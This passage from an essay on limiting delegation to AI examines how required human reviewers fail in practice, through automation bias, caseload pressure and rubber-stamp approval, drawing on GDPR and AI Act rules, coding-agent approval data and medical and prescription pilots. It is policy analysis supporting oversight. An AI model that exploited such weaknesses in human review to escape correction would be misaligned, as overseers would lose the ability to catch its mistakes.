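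The office could therefore reserve for humans the kinds of decision that do the most harm when they go wrong, add a few that exercise the widest range of skills, and cap how many of the rest it delegates to AI. The cap would still be arbitrary, but its exact level would matter less because humans would keep the most important decisions and the most useful practice.

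## Whether a required human reviewer limits delegation in practice

The benefits office can keep to its cap of 40 kinds of decision and still delegate the other 60 if its AI drafts the letters for those decisions and caseworkers approve whatever it writes. Requiring their approval doesn't prevent this.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on public-sector AI. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that the policies assume people can do this, while the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies also make faulty algorithms look safe to adopt and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

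Green's criticism applies to strict policies as well as lax ones. An agency can satisfy a ban on "solely" automated decisions by having someone approve them without checking. A requirement of "meaningful" review seems to rule that out, but it achieves little if people review badly even when they try.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

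In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide how much difference a later human decision makes. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It gave her her score and a broad explanation of how it calculates scores, but kept the details secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

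The court held that calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If the score plays such "a determining role", Article 22 prohibits calculating it unless one of the exceptions applies. The court worried that companies could otherwise avoid the article by treating the score as only a preparatory step. OQ would then have been unable to get an explanation, because the agency would have had no duty to give her one and the bank would not have had the information.

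This comes close to saying that an organisation delegates a decision when a machine in effect settles it. But the conclusion depends on a factual finding about what banks do, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The case also involved a score that one organisation supplied to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when caseworkers approve drafts from their own office's AI. And a government could pass a law authorising automated benefit decisions, provided it included safeguards.

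Even with good records, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer is deciding anything. Suppose the AI gets 2% of its drafts wrong and caseworkers catch every mistake. They approve 98% of the drafts. If the AI instead gets 10% wrong and they catch one mistake in five, they still approve 98%, but 8% of all the letters go out wrong.

### Article 14 and the second pair of eyes

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, not just sign off on their output. These systems include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely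 too much on a machine's answer.

These requirements are standards, and the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" weakens them further. The article sets no minimum review time, no maximum caseload and no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must find. A caseworker could be fully aware of automation bias and still have 200 letters to approve in one working day.

The article does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The preamble allows the system's operator to be one of the two. The requirement does not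 apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law, and those fields include many of the most likely users.

Requiring two checkers is somewhat arbitrary. If each checker wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, two checkers would both confirm 9% and three would all confirm 2.7%. The third checker costs as much as the second and prevents fewer mistakes, which is a reason to stop somewhere but doesn't prove that two is right. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both people look at the same blurred photograph and know that the system has declared a match, and if they make exactly the same mistakes, the second checker prevents none of them.

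Article 14's requirements don't apply yet, so nobody can say how well it works, and evidence about reviewers has to come from elsewhere. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that an amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as biometrics and benefits, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028, a year later than the original date.

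### Programmers who click "approve"

Some of the largest measurements come from programmers who use AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running code or deleting files. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at that time asked users by default to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 did so in over 40%. The rate rose gradually with experience, as one would expect if people came to trust the agent a little more each time.

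Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That may be true of many, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that more people are looking out for dangerous actions. In 32% of cases people interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. The study also covered only one company's product, and the people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

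Those who still approved actions by hand may not have been checking much either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure, like the 98% in the invented office, doesn't show how carefully users checked. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers measured this more directly. Partway through each tester's coding session, a research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

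The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been unusually careless. The company was also making a case for its own product, since it was about to replace manual approval with the automatic checker as the default on its individual and team plans. But even if programmers were three times as careful with their own projects, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

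Users do push back when they see more of the work at once. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, against 3% of requests to take a single action. Some presumably rejected a plan because they wanted something else, not because it was dangerous. Still, a plan shows where a series of actions leads, and White thought the self-torturer went wrong by judging each step only against the one before.

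### Doctors who take advice

Doctors seem to resist bad advice better than the testers did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38.

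Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments. That total includes assessments where the AI was right, so the experts must have followed its advice in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7% figure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth. The researchers had too little data left for a formal statistical test of either result.

A randomised trial in lung pathology was more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI model's help, and found that the help improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse. The AI's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. So most of the AI's mistakes did not lead a pathologist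 to give up a correct diagnosis.

This trial shows that an expert with AI can do better than an expert alone. To limit delegation, a reviewer also has to change the result when the AI is wrong. The AI in the trial was right about 98% of the time, so a pathologist who always agreed with it would have been right just as often. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials in which doctors used language models. In one, by Everett and colleagues, using AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. In another, by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care and took longer over them.

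*Due Process on Hold* (2026), which concerns food benefits in the United States, describes a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. That condition is awkward for an office that wants a reviewer for the cases its AI gets wrong.

### A thousand targets in a day

Even skilled reviewers need time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February. One officer approving 1,000 targets in that time, without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

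Many officers can review targets at the same time. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, which is a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts, or 125 if two people check each target separately. A large military could find that many people, and its planners may have examined many of the targets before the war. So the pace alone doesn't show that anyone approved a target without examining it properly.

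But a rule that a human must approve every strike doesn't require 63 people. The military could follow it with ten, though each target would then get less than five minutes, or less than two and a half if the number of targets doubled.

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

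Nobody can tell from this whether a longer review would have saved the school. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who saw nothing newer might have approved the strike even after an hour's thought.

### Approval in the benefits office

The office can run out of review time gradually. Suppose 20 caseworkers each spend seven hours a day approving the AI's letters, for a total of 8,400 minutes. A caseworker needs 12 minutes to read a file and reach her own view of it, so the staff can properly check 700 letters a day.

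| Letters a day | Minutes for each | Share staff could check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | 20 | 100% |
| 700 | 12 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 6 | 50% |
| 2,800 | 3 | 25% |
| 4,200 | 2 | 17% |

The office starts at 420 letters a day and increases that number in steps of 20, perhaps because more people claim or because managers ask the AI to draft more kinds of letter. Going from 700 to 720 leaves staff 20 seconds less to check each letter. Going from 4,180 to 4,200 leaves them about half a second less. The later steps are therefore harder to notice than the early ones, although by then staff can properly check only one letter in six.

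An auditor who looks for breaches of the rule will find none, because a caseworker has approved every letter. Yet the office now lets the AI settle at least five letters in six. The same thing could happen with no increase in claims if the office didn't replace caseworkers who left. An auditor who followed White's advice would compare the current two minutes per letter with the original 20, instead of with last month's figure.

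People who study oversight are familiar with this kind of pressure. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that people who review algorithms such as the one behind Gmail's spam protection are "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review.

### Making the reviewer matter

The office could set a minimum review time by having its software disable the "approve" button for 12 minutes. This would end two-minute approvals, but a caseworker could open a letter, do something else and come back to click. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, more time seemed to make the experts' errors smaller, which matters to a claimant whose payment depends on an amount, but the experts gave up correct judgements about as often as they did with less time.

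A limit of 35 letters per caseworker per day gives each letter the same 12 minutes, and a manager can check it from ordinary records. It may also reduce fatigue. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 or more requests, though glancing at a command is very different from reading a claimant's file. The main advantage is that the limit exposes a shortage of reviewers. If 1,400 letters arrive each day and staff may approve only 700, the queue grows by 700 a day. The office must then hire people, keep claimants waiting or ask openly for permission to delegate more. A caseload limit without money for staff could be cruel to claimants, who suffer from the delay.

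Neither limit guarantees that anyone finds mistakes. Even early in their sessions, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The office can check its own staff by planting errors in the drafts, as long as it corrects any they miss before the letters go out. If it plants 200 errors in three months and staff find 160, the detection rate is 80%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points.

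Such a test can't detect the effect of 20 more letters a day, but it would easily detect a fall from 80% to 60% over two years. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or staff will learn to spot the fakes. Inventing them takes someone who knows the work well, so the office should start while it still has experienced caseworkers. Green proposes that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm.

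The caseworker could instead decide the claim before she sees the AI's answer. She then has to read the file, and she keeps practising the skill that the office needs. This remedy takes the most time, because she spends the full 12 minutes on every claim. She may also change a correct answer when she sees the AI's, as the experts did 38 times after making their own estimates. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help improved diagnosis whether it came first or second, so deciding first may matter more for keeping skills than for immediate accuracy.

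The office could use this method for one letter in ten. At 1,400 letters a day, the 140 blind decisions would take 1,680 minutes and leave a little over five minutes for each remaining letter, instead of six. The office would learn how far its staff defer to the AI. If caseworkers disagree with it in 8% of blind decisions but change only 2% of the drafts they see first, they are probably approving many drafts they would otherwise question. A senior caseworker would have to review the disagreements, since the AI will be right in some of them.

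Asking the AI to explain itself takes less effort, but it may not help much. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The caseload limit and the planted errors work well together, because the limit gives staff time to review and the errors show whether they use it. The director could also count a kind of decision as delegated under her cap if caseworkers find fewer than 70% of the errors planted in it, whoever signs the letters. An office that already delegates 40 kinds would then have to improve the review or take some work back from the AI. Planting 200 errors in each of the 60 remaining kinds would take 12,000 a quarter, so she would have to test similar kinds together. The 70% threshold is as arbitrary as the cap of 40, but a supplier who wanted to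 lower it would have to say how many more wrong letters the office should send.

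## When a line may be moved

Suppose the director has held her limit at 40 transfers for three years, and the supplier asks her to raise it. He may have learned something she didn't know when she set it. Or he may be repeating the argument she rejected three years ago, to officials who have since grown used to the AI. If nobody can ever raise the limit, the office can't act on what it learns, but if officials raise it whenever someone offers a plausible reason, they will gradually delegate more and more to the AI.

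### A test for revision

Quinn and White both let people change course when the facts turn out differently from what they could have foreseen. The director can apply this by asking whether the people who set the limit would have set it elsewhere if they had known what she knows now. They probably expected AI to improve, but they couldn't know by how much or on which kinds of claim. So an improvement can count as unforeseen even if everyone expected some improvement.

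Bratman adds that people should not expect to regret the change. Officials can judge this by testing whether the reason for this transfer would apply equally well to every later one. If it would, it leads to 100 transfers, which they already know they would regret. Evidence that the AI makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers about rent passes this test, because it supports transferring rent claims but not medical claims.

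Budolfson wants people to learn as they go, and he thinks Bratman's view allows this. A self-torturer who discovers that the pain is less bad than he expected should presumably be able to move his stopping point up. But a person learns from a step only if it could have gone badly and somebody would have noticed if it had. The director should therefore ask the supplier what result would have counted against the move, and who could have seen it.

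"One more step is harmless" fails every test for moving the line. The director already believed it when she chose 40, and it is just as true of the 42nd transfer and the 43rd. Trying the 41st could not have shown otherwise, because it would do no noticeable harm whether 40 was far too low or already too high. The claim would be new information only if she had chosen 40 because she expected the 41st transfer to do visible damage.

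A move that fails the test isn't always irrational, because White's rule permits it if 41 is as reasonable a limit as 40. But the office would have no better reason to move the line than it had when it decided to stop.

The test also assumes that the original limit was reasonable, because Quinn's principle protects only reasonable strategies. If the director had set the limit at 95 by mistake, she could lower it without waiting for new facts. Suppliers could abuse this by calling any limit a mistake, so they should have to show that it was outside the reasonable range, not just that another number would have been slightly better.

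### One radiologist instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a method in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and caused no more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, which would mean about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

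Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers that a radiologist missed, and a second reader is there to prevent such misses. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a fall of 12%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that the new method prevents interval cancers. But it did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the researchers' aim.

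This is good evidence for moving a line. When Sweden adopted double reading, nobody could have known how one radiologist would do with an AI system that didn't exist yet. The trial could have shown that screening with the AI was worse, and the women's later diagnoses would have revealed this even if every radiologist had trusted the AI too much to notice. But the result supports only a limited change, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. It gives no direct support for letting the AI clear low-risk women by itself.

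The trial does not show what happens to radiologists who read far fewer mammograms for ten years. A health service that adopts the method would have to keep measuring the effects on them.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. It can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin, and it may not treat severe cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

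The state set these numbers before the pilot began, so loosening the review after 100 patients follows the plan rather than revising it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, physicians must also have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not have missed any "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, that should have made it block the prescription or pass the patient to a person. A company that misses a benchmark stays at its current stage. The state's description differs from ASCO's in some details, with two physicians approving each prescription in the first stage and weekly, then monthly, reviews later.

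A hundred patients can't show much. An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement among 100 patients. If none of the 100 is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without harm it could still be as high as 0.6%. A rate that high may be acceptable for acne creams but would be reckless for insulin.

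Agreement is also an imperfect measure. Physicians who see the AI's choice first may defer to it, and two physicians sometimes disagree with each other. In slides about an earlier pilot, the State of Utah uses a better comparison. It reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, though this doesn't show whether patients got better.

Nolla reports its results to the state every month, and outside auditors and academic organisations examine records of the AI's decisions. That is much better than letting the company assess itself. However, ASCO AI in Oncology notes that Nolla's chief medical adviser is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. It would be safer if nobody with a stake in moving to the next stage helped to produce the agreement rate.

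The earlier pilot shows how the terms can change while a pilot is running. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that physicians were still approving every renewal in advance, and promised to involve the Board more. The Board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

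Originally, Doctronic could ask for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed this to 250 in each group of medicines, although Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already reported the stricter version in January. The state also removed two drugs from the list. Anyone could have foreseen that 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills would reveal little about asthma drugs, so the state was correcting a poor threshold, not responding to a surprise. It was right to tighten the rule, and could easily have loosened it again if that had been a mistake.

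The stricter threshold matters because there have been few cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, but with about 190 medicines on the list, few of the groups can have had many cases.

Utah can reverse the stages. Within 24 hours of a severe adverse event, a serious system failure or a data breach, the company must tell the state, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. These triggers suit sudden events better than a slow decline, which somebody would have to spot in the monthly reports. The state can also end a pilot at any time and for any reason. Returning to full review would become harder if the service grew. If two physicians each spent five minutes on every prescription,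 reviewing 3,000 a week would take 500 hours, the weekly work of about 13 full-time physicians. A company that had employed three to review weekly samples would probably have to suspend the service.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to designs like these because they make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Since the state announced the stages at the start, the group is objecting to the plan itself. The state can answer that a fixed plan with benchmarks is reasonable for a low-risk treatment.

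Utah has a harder time answering the same objection about the pilots as a series. It began with prescription renewals because the task is narrow, then allowed new prescriptions for acne. It has also approved an AI that will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. Each pilot has its own stages, but none of them limits the number of pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes controlled drugs and emergency care for now, but says that "nothing is excluded forever". It promises to demand more evidence as the risk rises. To keep that promise, it would have to compare each new pilot with ordinary medical care, not only with the previous one.

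### Britain's new rule on automated decisions

Britain inherited Article 22's general ban on solely automated decisions from the EU. But under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The Act keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. In Britain, the benefits office would therefore find it easier to automate rent claims than disability claims.

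The government had set out much of its case in a 2021 consultation, *Data: a new direction*. It said that organisations were unsure what Article 22 meant, and that keeping enough people to review automated decisions might become impractical as those decisions multiplied. Ministers later also emphasised economic growth and productivity. Most respondents to the consultation opposed removing Article 22 altogether, and the government kept a right to human intervention.

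Organisations discovered the uncertainty by trying to follow the rule. It is a good reason to clarify Article 22, and the Act does so by defining a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". It is a weaker reason to permit more of these decisions. The other reasons were not new. People who wrote the original rule knew that human review costs money and that computers would make more decisions, which is why they wanted a rule. The worry about reviewers is especially close to the supplier's argument, because it treats the growth of automation as a reason to relax the limit on it.

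A government could have better justified dropping the old rule by citing evidence that human reviewers often miss mistakes. If the rule mostly produced people who clicked "approve", little would be lost without it. But the new safeguards depend on people realising that something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and one in ten of the people affected by those mistakes asks for a human review. Even if the reviewer corrects all 50 mistakes, 450 remain.

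Parliament was entitled to change the rule anyway. It didn't draw the original line, and Quinn's principle doesn't cover keeping to a plan that somebody else made. The test only shows that most of the reasons for the change were available when the line was drawn.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change, rewording Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. The July 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules came from a separate proposal and did not change Article 22.

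### Procedures for revision

An institution can't rely on its officials to apply a test honestly when a budget is at stake, so it also needs a procedure for moving a line. Setting stages in advance, as in Utah, helps because people decide what would justify the next step before they depend on the answer. But the stages constrain people less if the rules for changing them are loose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the office's director amend Doctronic's plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the director can easily correct a bad threshold but can also weaken a good one almost as easily.

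The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. Utah's permissions last 12 months, and the state may extend them at most twice. If the state does nothing, the permission ends and the old rule applies again. If the benefits office instead put an expiry date on its limit, doing nothing would remove the limit. An office that wants to guard against drift should put the date on the permission. Even then, officials may renew it automatically once nobody remembers how to manage without the AI.

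Requiring a supermajority makes every change harder, whatever the reason for it. It would have protected the board of nine from its shifting majorities. But if the board needs six votes to raise the limit, four members who dislike AI could block a change supported by evidence as good as Sweden's.

Waiting periods are better suited to learning, provided they last as long as the harm takes to appear. Interval cancers can take up to two years to appear, so a six-month pause in the Swedish trial would have been nearly useless. Nolla's first stage is measured in patients rather than time, so a hundred people could sign up within days, before anyone knew whether their skin had improved.

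The most direct remedy is to put the burden of proof on whoever wants the next step. A supplier who only has to show that a transfer does no detectable harm can succeed by running a small study, so he should have to rule out a harm of some stated size, as the Swedish researchers did. The office must also keep comparing new methods with the original baseline. If each new method may be up to 20% worse than the one it replaces, five changes in a row could raise the rate of interval cancers, for instance, to almost two and a half times its starting level. Statisticians who design drug trials worry about the same kind of creep, and White would recognise it as the self-torturer's mistake.

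Proof of this kind can be expensive. No benefits office will run a trial with 106,000 people for every transfer, and requiring proof that nobody can provide amounts to a ban. The office could reduce the expense by testing larger changes in fewer branches. If it has eight branches, two could go from 40 transfers to 50 while the others stay at 40. Ten more transfers are more likely to have a visible effect than one. If the experiment goes badly, the other six branches still have people who can do the work.

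### Loss of skill and the way back

All these procedures lose much of their value if the office can't return to the old arrangement. The decline among the Polish colonoscopy doctors is worrying because it showed up when they worked without AI, as they would have to if a hospital switched it off.

Some skills last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' control handling and instrument scanning were often rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Correcting an AI's decisions about benefits is probably more like these mental tasks than like moving the controls.

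An office that plans to take work back from AI in ten years will depend on people it hasn't hired yet, and they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without AI help. In a test soon afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. Among those who used AI, people who asked it to explain things did better than those who only let it write the code. The experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career.

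The office can test whether it could go back by switching off the AI for one week a year for a kind of decision it has transferred, and having caseworkers decide those claims. If 200 claims arrive that week and each takes 12 minutes, the test takes 40 hours of work. Testing all 40 kinds each year would take 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time post. The office should spread this work across many people so that they all get practice. If they can't keep up or make many more mistakes than they used to, the office is losing its ability to go back and should not make another transfer until it has regained it.

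Sometimes it will be too late for a line to do much good. White discusses a case in which you get a large reward only if you do a boring and pointless task on both Saturday and Sunday. If you skip Saturday, you shouldn't bother on Sunday, even though the only reasonable plan was to do both. Likewise, once nobody at an office can recognise a wrong decision, the office gains little by keeping a rule that a caseworker must sign every letter, and would do better to pay for outside experts.

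This could reward an office for its own neglect, since officials who let experienced staff leave could then say that human review had become impracticable. A possible reply comes from White's example, in which going to the pub first was no excuse for coming home without the promised milk. If the office can still hire and train people, even at considerable cost, it can't treat the shortage as an unforeseen fact that entitles it to move the line.
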